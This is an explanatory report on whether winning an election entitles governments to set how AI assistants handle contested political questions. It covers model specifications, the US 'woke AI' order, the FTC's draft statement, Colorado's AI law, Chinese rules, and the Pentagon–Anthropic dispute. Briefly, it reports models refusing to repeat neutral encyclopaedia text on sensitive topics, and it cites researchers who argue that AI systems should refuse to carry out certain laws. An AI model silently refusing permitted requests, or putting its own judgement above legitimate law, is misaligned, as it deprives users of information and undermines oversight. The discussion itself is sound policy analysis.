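# When does an electoral mandate justify imposing values on AI used by the whole public?

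## How an assistant gets its values, and what an electoral mandate is

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots and agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that large parts of the public use for work, study and advice. Some of the questions people ask them are politically contested. Governments have begun to tell the companies how assistants should handle these questions, and some governments argue that winning an election entitles them to do so. They appeal to an electoral mandate, which is the authority that election winners claim, from the result itself, to carry out particular policies.

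People who disagree about that argument mostly hold one of five positions. Some want the elected majority to decide how assistants treat contested matters. Others accept majority rule but want rights to limit it. A third group would leave the choice to companies and their users. A fourth would give it to arm's-length bodies, which the state founds and funds but ministers cannot direct day to day. A fifth favours citizens' assemblies, in which residents drawn by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

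Politics makes up a modest share of what assistants do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations in the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in roughly 0.01%. Far more often, they wanted to follow the news, research a policy or find out where a candidate stood, so most of any political influence an assistant has would have to come from ordinary explanations.

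### From a written document to an answer

A company first trains a language model on a large amount of text. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes the result as a system that continues a text according to the statistical patterns in its training data. After "Once upon a", for example, the likely next word is "time". A model at this stage has no settled way of handling political questions. The company then trains it further, on chosen examples and on people's judgements of its answers, so that it follows human requests and values. Researchers call this work alignment, and Caputo points out that it raises the question of whose values the model should follow.

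An assistant gets some of its values from people who never set out to supply them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people judge the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they liked. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* in Ars Technica, OpenAI acknowledges that these people tend to prefer answers that match their own politics. An assistant can therefore acquire a political slant that nobody wrote down.

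The companies write down their aims in a document generally called a model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

OpenAI's employees write its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone on staff may propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Public feedback has led to many changes, but the company makes the decisions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did this because models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

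The core of the Spec is a ranking of instructions. The October 2025 version has five levels (OpenAI, 2025). At the top are root rules, which come only from the Spec and which nobody can override in a conversation. Below them, in order, are system rules, which only OpenAI can set; instructions from developers who build products on the model; instructions from users; and guidelines, which even a hint from the context can override. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly waives the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the 2026 text with its predecessor and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

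Objectivity sits in the middle of the ranking. It is a default, meaning what an assistant does unless the user asks for something different. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers may currently ask the model explicitly to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it expects the user to like it. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that most of the other rules are also changeable defaults, with firm limits only where OpenAI thinks people need protection.

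Anthropic names the writers of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), listing five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Vice describes Amanda Askell, the company's in-house philosopher, as the main writer. The document reads quite differently from OpenAI's. It is written primarily for Claude and generally favours cultivating judgement over laying down rules. It includes seven hard constraints that no instruction can unlock, among them bans on helping to build mass-casualty weapons and on producing child sexual abuse material. Nearly everything else is adjustable. For instance, Claude offers balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but a business using it for debate practice may switch this off.

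After training, a developer (Anthropic's word is "operator") can tailor the assistant to a particular product by adding instructions, which the user may never see, to the start of every conversation. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. This layer is the quickest to change because the model doesn't have to be retrained. OpenAI has promised never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT. Users then add their own layer through custom instructions, the product's memory of past chats, or requests in the conversation.

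Training can lag behind the document or teach something the company did not intend, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully match the Spec. Still, the companies' choices seem to affect how their models behave. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compares four language models on three versions of the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about sacrificing one person to save five. All four favoured pulling a lever to divert the trolley, and did so more often than human participants. Claude rarely chose to push someone off a bridge or to give up one patient for five others, while the other three models often did. Engel attributes such differences to what each company does after the initial training, much of which is undisclosed. Any government that changes an assistant's values is therefore replacing choices made by unelected people.

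### How a government can change the answer

Governments have at least six means of doing this, and they differ a good deal in how openly they work.

- Buying conditions. The state refuses to buy assistants that fail its standards. A US order of July 2025, Ars Technica reported, barred "woke" AI from federal contracts. Such a condition formally covers only what the government buys, though a supplier may find it cheaper to build one model for everybody.
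- Consumer law. A regulator can treat it as deception if a company advertises an even-handed assistant and sells a slanted one.
- Content law. The legislature orders or forbids certain kinds of answer.
- Licensing. A company needs permission before it can offer an assistant, and the licensing authority can make that permission depend on how the assistant answers test questions.
- Funding a public model. The state pays for an assistant of its own and leaves the private ones alone.
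- Private pressure. An official telephones a company and mentions an investigation, or a contract. There may be no text for a court to review or for voters to judge.

The content of a rule matters more here than the means of imposing it. A floor rule forbids conduct that nearly everyone rejects or that is already illegal, such as an assistant helping someone abuse a child. A disclosure rule, such as a law requiring companies to publish their model specifications, makes a company reveal how it steers its model but leaves the steering to the company. A viewpoint rule favours or disfavours one side of a question on which citizens reasonably disagree. An example would be a law requiring assistants to present nuclear power as the country's best source of energy.

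Most of the dispute about mandates concerns viewpoint rules. Hardly anybody needs an election result to justify a ban on helping child abusers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic already have one, and the losing party's voters want it as much as the winner's. Disclosure rules have drawbacks, such as exposing trade secrets, but they don't change the assistant's answers, and they give the government's supporters and opponents the same information. Under a viewpoint rule, people who voted against a policy get the winners' side of the argument from a tool they use for homework and job applications, so they can fairly ask what gave the winners the right to impose the rule.

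Viewpoint rules and floor rules are not always easy to tell apart, because the difference depends on a law's effect on the answers, not its title. A ban on "bias" may work as a viewpoint rule if the government decides which answers count as biased. A legislature can also stretch a floor rule by declaring that an ongoing disagreement is really a matter of harm.

### Mandate and legitimacy

A party that claims a mandate is claiming that it promised a policy and that voters authorised that policy by electing it. The second claim is weaker, because a voter in a representative democracy makes what Engel calls a "highly aggregated decision", choosing a candidate or party that is acceptable all things considered. It is therefore doubtful how far that choice authorises any single policy.

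Legitimacy, a broader idea than a mandate, is a decision-maker's right to make decisions that bind even people who disagree with them. Engel reviews the main grounds philosophers have given for it: citizens have consented, or would have; those in power have acted fairly; or the government does people a real service. On any of these accounts, a government can be legitimate without a mandate for the policy at hand. For example, few people think a government has no right to respond to an epidemic or bank failure that no manifesto mentioned.

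It helps to pull apart three things that people run together when they say a government "can" do something.

Legal power comes from constitutions and statutes. German constitutional law, which Engel uses as his example, requires an explicit basis in statute for any interference with freedom or property, so a minister's phone call to an AI company could fail that test however popular the minister was. An election gives the winners offices, and the powers come with the offices. A government with a one-seat majority ordinarily has the same legal powers as one that won in a landslide, even if it promised nothing.

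The philosophers are concerned with the moral right to act, since a legally valid law can still wrong those it binds. A mandate is supposed to give the losers a reason to go along with a policy they dislike, because they had a vote, they lost, and they may win next time. The chance of winning next time matters because, for Engel, a government stays legitimate only while the ruling party can still lose the next election.

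Public acceptance means that people believe the government has the right to decide, whether or not it does. Surveys and experiments can measure this belief, and political scientists usually divide its sources into "input" (we had a say) and "output" (the government solves problems). Engel and colleagues tested the two in a laboratory. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed a 30% tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default, the recipient was random, but participants could pay a little to switch to a system in which their votes counted. The more personal influence the system gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax.

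Engel concludes that participants valued the vote largely as a way of getting the money where they wanted it to go, rather than simply for having a say. Most believed, correctly, that other people would choose recipients the participants found acceptable too. This was one experiment, mostly with students, and charities are an easier subject than national politics. But if the finding carries over to AI, people who tell a pollster that the majority should set an assistant's values may say so because they expect to agree with the majority.

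### An invented case: the "patriotic AI" law

Suppose a country holds a free and fair election. One party campaigns on a promise of "patriotic AI" and beats its only rival by 52% to 48%. Once in office, it follows the normal procedure to pass a law requiring every assistant with more than a million users to present the nation's history favourably by default.

This is a viewpoint rule, imposed by content law. Citizens reasonably disagree about how to judge their country's past, and a family whose grandparents the state expelled will use the same assistants as everyone else. The law is fairly mild, though. It covers only the default, so users can still get a critical account by asking for one, and an assistant might describe the past "favourably" without saying anything false, by covering the achievements first and the massacres later. The law does not specify when omission becomes lying. The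 campaign slogan was also vague, since before the election "patriotic AI" could have meant a state-funded model or a preference for domestic suppliers.

OpenAI's red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in October 2026, prevent local adaptation from overriding anything above the level of a guideline, including objectivity, but make an exception for legal compliance. So OpenAI could probably obey the law without breaking its own rules, and it has promised to be open about changes it makes because of local laws.

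Deciding how to obey is harder. The company could retrain the model, but Askell and colleagues observe that training Claude even in quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model. This suggests that an assistant trained to flatter one country's past might start to slant its answers on other subjects. A standing instruction in the system message would be easier to contain and withdraw, but in ChatGPT it would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise not to use such messages to undermine objectivity.

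This report assumes that the government has the legal power to impose values on AI assistants, unless a court finds that the constitution protects what assistants tell people. Whether the public accepts the policy is unknown, because some of the 52% who voted for the party did so for its tax policy, and some of the other 48% may like the idea. The five positions disagree about whether the government has the moral right to impose these values, and whether winning an election by four points can give it that right.

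## What governments have done to shape assistants' answers

### The US order on "woke AI"

The best-known US measure is narrower than the invented law because it covers only what the government buys. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so Congress did not vote on this one.

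The first principle is truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second principle is ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

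Under that exception, a model can give a civil servant the strongest case for reparations if asked for it. The order also lets companies meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its specification or its test results. A company can therefore keep a contested judgment in its model if it discloses it. The truth-seeking principle has no such exception, so an agency could reject a model it thought was wrong about history, no matter how much the company had disclosed.

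Trump gave three examples of the problem. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other races, and a third answered that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. People on both sides of the diversity policy debate could call the first a plain mistake, but the order's description of DEI goes well beyond such cases and includes "incorporation of concepts" like unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order is a viewpoint rule because citizens reasonably disagree about how much systemic racism explains, and the order names no dogma from the other side.

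On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, issued instructions for carrying out the order. Its director's memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), also known as M-26-04, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts for language models must include the two principles, and agencies should amend old contracts where practicable. Staff must have a way to report answers that break the principles. If a company refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under Trump's order the company then pays the cost of removing the model.

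The memo exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them as well. It does not govern how agencies regulate anyone else's use of AI, and it lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

It mostly demands paperwork. Every seller must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. An agency can also ask how the system prompt handles questions open to interpretation, or how the model did on tests for political bias, such as pairs of matching questions about opposing parties. It can ask about any change the company made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government, wording that covers both China and Colorado.

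Vought's version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* noted that "woke" appears in the memo only in the title of Trump's order, and that the text reads more like ordinary guidance for high-risk contracts. Yet David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that the order was mainly aimed at DEI. Agencies could therefore use the same contract clause to apply something close to a disclosure rule if they follow the memo closely, or a viewpoint rule if they read it in light of the order.

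Neither document stops a company from selling the public a different model from the one it sells the government. Trump's order even says the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private marketplace.

### The FTC and the "suppression of accuracy"

A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, proposed to intervene in that marketplace. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on 1 July 2026, concerns any company that markets an AI system.

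The legal route is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC has since 1984 asked whether a company's claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Anthropic has marketed Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI has sold its assistant, Grok, as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The new argument is that customers who hear such claims expect the system to give the best answer it can, so a company deceives them if it has secretly trained the system to put some other goal first.

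The FTC objects only to deliberate steering that the company hides, and accepts that models sometimes invent facts because of the limits of the technology. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) quotes the main example, in which a developer secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices". The firm adds that businesses that adapt somebody else's model for their own customers also face this risk.

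A company can protect itself by telling people what its model is for. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that the disclosure must be clear and conspicuous enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service is not sufficient.

Moriarty (2026), a privacy lawyer who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the legal analysis concerns what companies claim about their models, not what the models tell people. A company that wants a "woke" chatbot may build one, provided it neither states nor implies the opposite. In *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the advocacy group Free Press warns that the FTC could punish a company because its model included information about slavery. The draft as it stands does not support that reading,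 since accurate information about slavery is not a distortion and the company would also have to be hiding an aim.

Still, the draft gives little guidance on what counts as a distortion. Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that it doesn't clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological objectives", and to raise constitutional free-speech objections. PPC Land found that the draft doesn't distinguish ideological steering from the routine safety training that nearly every developer does.

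This is a disclosure rule in form. Whether it stays one depends on whose departures from accuracy the FTC pursues. Moriarty describes a text full of warnings about progressive indoctrination, which in effect treats every AI product as carrying an implied promise not to lean left. The same theory would apply to a company that secretly tilted its assistant to the right, and a later FTC could use it that way. If the agency demanded warning labels from only one side, it would be enforcing a viewpoint rule under the name of consumer protection. The AI cases that DiResta reviews do not settle this, because they concern more ordinary false claims. In one, companies sold an advertising service that they claimed listened to people's conversations through their devices, when they were really reselling email lists.

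The FTC (2026) announced that its members had approved the draft for public comment by two votes to none. The unanimity is less significant because, as Moriarty notes, the agency no longer has any members from the minority party. The law limits one party to three of the five seats, which is supposed to guarantee some dissent. The FTC drafted the statement because Trump had ordered it in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025. The agency missed the order's 90-day deadline by almost four months.

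### The clash with Colorado

Trump ordered an explanation of when federal law overrides, or "preempts", state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs. He had Colorado in mind. Its AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" when software helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes this as a broad duty to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, which means a worse result for one group even if nobody intended it.

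The FTC reasons that a company facing such a duty may quietly change accurate outputs to even out results between groups. In the FTC's view, a company that does this while still advertising accuracy deceives its customers, and obeying a state law does not excuse the deception.

On 9 April 2026, as PPC Land reports, xAI sued Colorado over its law. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law itself forced companies to discriminate, and three days later a federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it. In May, before the draft appeared, the legislature repealed the law and passed a replacement, by 57 votes to 6 in the state House. A second Arnold & Porter advisory, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), calls the replacement a lighter framework that focuses on disclosure. The FTC still says in its draft that the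 new law raises many of the same concerns.

The draft's preemption argument is weaker than the FTC's announcement suggests. The announcement accused Colorado of coercing companies to advance "the state's ideological objectives", but the legal claim is only that federal law overrides a state law "to the extent it conflicts" with it, and Moriarty observes that the FTC never finds a conflict. A company could apparently obey both governments by adjusting its outputs as Colorado requires and telling its customers that it does so. Moriarty also notes that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, called the doctrine behind the argument "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general and defending states against federal power.

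Colorado's law matters here because two elected governments classify the same rule differently, though the law has little to do with what an assistant tells someone about history or immigration. Moriarty reports that the revised law measures AI systems against existing federal and state civil rights laws, which would make it a floor rule, since it forbids what is already illegal. The FTC sees it as a state imposing its ideology. The underlying dispute is about disparate impact, on which Americans have disagreed for decades, and they are no closer to agreement when the discrimination is algorithmic.

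At the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register (the US government's official record) still listed the FTC's draft as proposed. No final version appears to have been published since. Even a final policy statement would only announce how the FTC intends to use its existing powers, without creating new legal duties. Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though PYMNTS's *Colorado Pares Back AI Law as FTC Raises New Questions* reports that enforcement remains on hold while the state writes detailed rules and the constitutional challenge continues. No court has yet ruled on the FTC's preemption theory.

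### What American voters had heard

Trump's government could cite campaign promises as some support for the first of these measures. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Trump had told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. He revoked the order on his first day back in office.

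A voter who read that passage could fairly have expected a government hostile to left-wing ideas in AI. But the passage contained nothing about which models federal agencies could buy or who would judge a model's neutrality. The phrase "free speech" is also ambiguous, since it fits leaving assistants' answers alone at least as well as it fits removing one ideology from them.

The FTC's proposal has a weaker claim to an electoral mandate. The platform did not suggest treating a slanted answer as consumer fraud or overriding state AI laws. Moriarty recalls that on 1 July 2025 the Senate, which Republicans had won at the same election as the presidency, voted 99 to 1 to strike out a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump turned to an executive order only after an attempt to put the ban into a defence bill also failed. Anyone who claims that voters had authorised federal preemption therefore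 has to explain why nearly all their senators voted against it.

### Rules in China and Britain

China has a far plainer viewpoint rule, a legal requirement that AI-generated content reflect "core socialist values" (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*). It is part of the interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023 for generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could shape public opinion must also go through a security assessment, which is close to a licensing requirement.

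Dai and colleagues found results consistent with such a rule. They collected Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, including 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese internet, and asked several models to repeat it every two weeks. Because encyclopaedia text is worded very neutrally, a refusal to repeat it is probably due to the subject. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, refused the sensitive Chinese topics at high rates, and OpenAI's systems did not.

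In China, no party can compete with the Communist Party for national power, so the rule has no electoral mandate. Anyone who thinks a mandate justifies viewpoint rules has to say whether the same rule would become acceptable if a party had put it in its manifesto and won a free election. If it would not, the rule must have some fault besides the lack of an election.

Britain's latest step is a consultation on chatbots that produce illegal content, which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened on 8 December 2026. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives as examples child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and encouragement to suicide or self-harm.

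The Online Safety Act already covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share what they make, but not standalone chatbots that do neither. Because of this gap, when the regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images from Grok, it could not investigate the separate Grok service in the same way. Under the government's plan, companies would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom could fine companies that fail to do so up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

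This is a floor rule, because it concerns only content that is already illegal. Parliament used the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to give ministers the power to close the gap. After the consultation closes on 26 January 2027, ministers will decide which services to include and what to require of them, and will then lay regulations in Parliament. How much the rule covers also depends on what the criminal law forbids, which a future majority could change.

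### Pressure without a public rule

Private pressure is harder to trace than any of these measures, partly because a company may adjust before anyone asks it to. Dai and colleagues note that in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office, OpenAI announced a change to its moderation policies to give priority to "intellectual freedom". The timing is some evidence of political pressure, but not proof. OpenAI may have been anticipating what the new government wanted or responding to customers who disliked refusals, and outsiders can't tell which.

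The same researchers found that an assistant's treatment of a contested subject can change from one fortnight to the next with no public announcement or explanation. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began to refuse text about Israel much more often. In early September, its newer model, GPT-5, began to refuse text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion pills by post. No one has shown that the bill caused the refusals, and the researchers offer such findings as leads for further investigation. Refusals were rare overall, at 1.2% to 3.9% of the whole set of texts, depending on the model.

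The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to advise on difficult content decisions, sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, according to *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box*, by Board member Asare-Kyei (2026). The Board asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or the answers to them from AI companies, and whether they had told companies to produce or withhold particular information, or to promote or avoid particular opinions.

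None of the 16 supplied the information. Twelve replied that they did not have it, or had no relevant policy. Britain's technology department said the search would cost too much, and did not reply when the Board narrowed its request. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny that it held anything, citing national security among other reasons. India's Election Commission refused, citing commercial confidentiality and trade secrets, and refused again on appeal. South Africa's communications department sent no formal response.

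Asare-Kyei treats the results as evidence of secrecy, which is fair for the last four agencies. The twelve are harder to interpret, because an agency that has never contacted an AI company would truthfully say that it holds no records, and so would one whose officials made their requests by telephone. The Board also chose countries partly for their workable information laws, and it did not include the United States. The results therefore don't show that governments are privately pressuring AI companies, but they also give little reason to think that governments aren't.

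Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on how many government requests for users' data they receive and how many they grant. OpenAI also publishes its policy on official requests to remove or restrict content, and says it may tell the users concerned. Asare-Kyei finds almost nothing in these reports about what governments asked for.

Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the FTC's draft treats changing a model's outputs in response to political or public pressure as conduct that could deceive consumers. On that reading, a company that quietly changed its model's outputs under pressure from the White House would be breaking federal consumer law, but an FTC with no opposition members would decide whether to bring the case.

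## The case for letting the elected majority decide

Citizens disagree about how AI assistants should treat contested subjects. People who would let an elected government set an assistant's values argue that voting is the fairest way to settle this disagreement, because it gives everyone's opinion equal weight.

### Why majority rule is fair

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May made this idea precise in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. May considered a group choosing between two options, in which each member votes for one of them or abstains, and set four conditions for the rule that turns their votes into a result:

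- The rule always produces a result, which may be a tie.
- It treats voters alike. If two people swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- It treats the options alike. If every voter changed sides, the result would change sides too.
- It responds to votes. If an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

May proved that simple majority rule meets all four conditions and that no other rule does.

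Suppose five people vote on a law requiring AI assistants to describe their country's history favourably. Two are in favour, two are against and one abstains. Because the voting rule treats voters alike, only the totals matter. Because it also treats the options alike, equal totals must produce a tie. If the fifth person now votes in favour, a rule that responds to votes has to pass the law by three to two. The same reasoning works for any number of people.

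Voting rules other than majority rule tend to favour one option or one person. If a law needs four votes out of five, three supporters lose to two opponents, so the rule favours leaving things as they are. If one of the five voters gets three votes because she is a historian, she and one ally can beat the other three by four to three. The group could avoid both problems by declaring a tie unless all five agree, or by tossing a coin, but then most people's votes would make no difference.

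The theorem covers only two options, but a country could have more: assistants could be favourable, critical or balanced about its history, or could ask each user which they prefer. With three or more options, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Whoever decides which pair to vote on can then influence which option wins.

It is also debatable whether a fair rule should treat the options alike. Someone who thinks the state needs a special reason to interfere with what people read will want a rule that favours leaving assistants alone. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for amendments because their drafters wanted to make some changes difficult.

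Majority rule also appeals to people who only want to get their own way. The political scientist Douglas Rae suggested in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), and Michael Taylor proved the same year, that it gives a voter the best chance of being on the winning side. Their result assumes that every voter is equally likely to support a proposal, that voters decide independently, and that a voter minds an unwanted proposal passing as much as a wanted one failing. With five voters who are each as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, a voter has about a 69% chance of being on the winning side under majority rule, compared with about 53% if proposals need unanimous support.

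| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Chance that a given voter gets the result they want |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (simple majority) | 68.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 62.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 53.1% |

Majority rule always puts the larger group on the winning side, so it is the best rule for someone who is equally likely to be any of the voters. But the benefit to each person shrinks as the electorate grows. On the same assumptions, a voter among a million gets the result they want about 50.04% of the time.

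Real voters aren't independent, and many know in advance which side they will be on. The odds Rae and Taylor calculated are little help to a persistent minority, which loses most votes on the matters it cares about. Those odds also don't reflect how much each person has at stake.

### Disagreements about rights

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron answered the objection that no majority may vote away rights such as free speech. He argued that people who care about rights disagree about what those rights are. For example, one citizen may think that the hypothetical "patriotic AI" law violates users' right to receive information. Another may value free speech just as much but think that it protects people, not the default settings of a commercial product. Someone has to decide whether the right covers those settings, even though both citizens support free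 speech.

Handing the question to a court still leaves it to a vote, because judges vote too, and on the US Supreme Court five votes beat four. The choice is therefore about whose votes should count. Waldron thinks citizens should settle the question through the representatives they elect, because this treats each of them as capable of thinking about rights.

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), Waldron limits the argument to societies with working elections and courts, where most people take individual and minority rights seriously and disagree about them in good faith. Critics say that letting the majority decide makes it the judge in its own case. Waldron answers that everyone bound by a decision has a stake in it, whoever makes it, and that the people who vote for a law are not always those who benefit, as when all-male parliaments first gave women the vote.

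The argument has a gap when applied to AI assistants. Waldron is concerned with questions on which a society needs a common decision despite its disagreements. A country needs one law on abortion, but it can manage with several assistants that describe its history differently, much as it manages with several newspapers. Anyone who uses Waldron to defend a viewpoint rule must therefore show that the country needs a single answer. They might argue that citizens who get their facts from opposing assistants would struggle to govern themselves together, but that prediction needs evidence.

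In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the principle that a society should advance everyone's interests equally, and that people must be able to see that it does. This is difficult because everyone makes mistakes and people's ideas about the common good tend to suit their own interests and backgrounds. If a few people decide for everyone else, however sincerely, the rest have reason to suspect that their interests count for less. Everyone can recognise an equal vote as equal treatment, even when they disagree about what equality requires.

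Christiano's worry about bias fits AI companies rather well, since the people who judge a model's answers during training can pass on their own politics to it without being dishonest. But his argument also limits majorities. Their authority comes from public equality, so they lose it if they vote to publicly treat some citizens as inferiors.

### Somebody sets the values anyway

If a government can't set an assistant's values, the company's unelected staff remain in charge of them. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, note that Anthropic's original constitution for Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. Voters had no say in whether to include Apple's terms, whatever their merits.

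Kolt and colleagues want developers to rely more on law by designing AI systems to follow the legal rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing. For example, an assistant that writes advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims, even if fraud law didn't apply to the assistant itself. Their main reason is that, in a democracy, law comes from a process that the public can see and influence. Citizens can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. When the legislature changes a law, it also changes what the AI system should do. But the public has little part in writing a company's specification and often can't see how the company made its choices.

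This argument supports floor rules better than viewpoint rules. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with the law as a "lower bound" for good behaviour, since the law doesn't address many moral questions and contains only a small part of a community's values. Laws against fraud and theft are very different from a law on how to describe the nation's past. Still, if an open and accountable process gives fraud law its authority, it also gives some authority to a viewpoint rule made through the same process.

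Even these researchers don't always defer to the legislature. They argue that a well-designed AI system would refuse to carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about laws, such as an unfair tax, that mainly harm a minority too weak to change them, because a system that picks which laws to follow could damage the rule of law.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

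American officials made the comparison between elected leaders and company staff in 2026, during a dispute over how the military could use Claude. That dispute was about uses such as surveillance rather than what an assistant tells the public, but it raised the same question of who has the right to set limits.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the US Department of Defense had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company that the department had other suppliers and that they would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

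Three days later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and told defence contractors to stop doing business with it.

The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had already made the democratic case, objecting to any company that dictates policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the analyst Ben Thompson noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not accountable to the public, and asked what the standard should be if not laws passed by an elected Congress. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, argued that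 even a clause against targeting innocent civilians would give the supplier a say in who counts as a civilian.

The best version of this argument comes from *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026), by a law student who agrees with both of Anthropic's limits and calls the government's retaliation a brazen abuse of power. Gantt objects that the company was deciding on behalf of almost 350 million Americans, who had no way to remove it. A new chief executive could quietly drop the limits. If the department had accepted the limits, voters would have learned less about their government's plans, and Congress would have felt less pressure to legislate. Gantt points out that Anthropic itself asked for a "statutory process" in June 2026, after the government forced it to disable its newest models.

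Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replies that the critics conflate letting elected leaders make national security decisions with requiring a private company to supply its products for any purpose the government likes, on terms the government sets. In Wiblin's view, democracy requires only the first. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic had to sign, but it doesn't address Gantt's point that the limits belong in law. The word "veto" also overstates the company's power. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the department and could not directly see how the department used the model.

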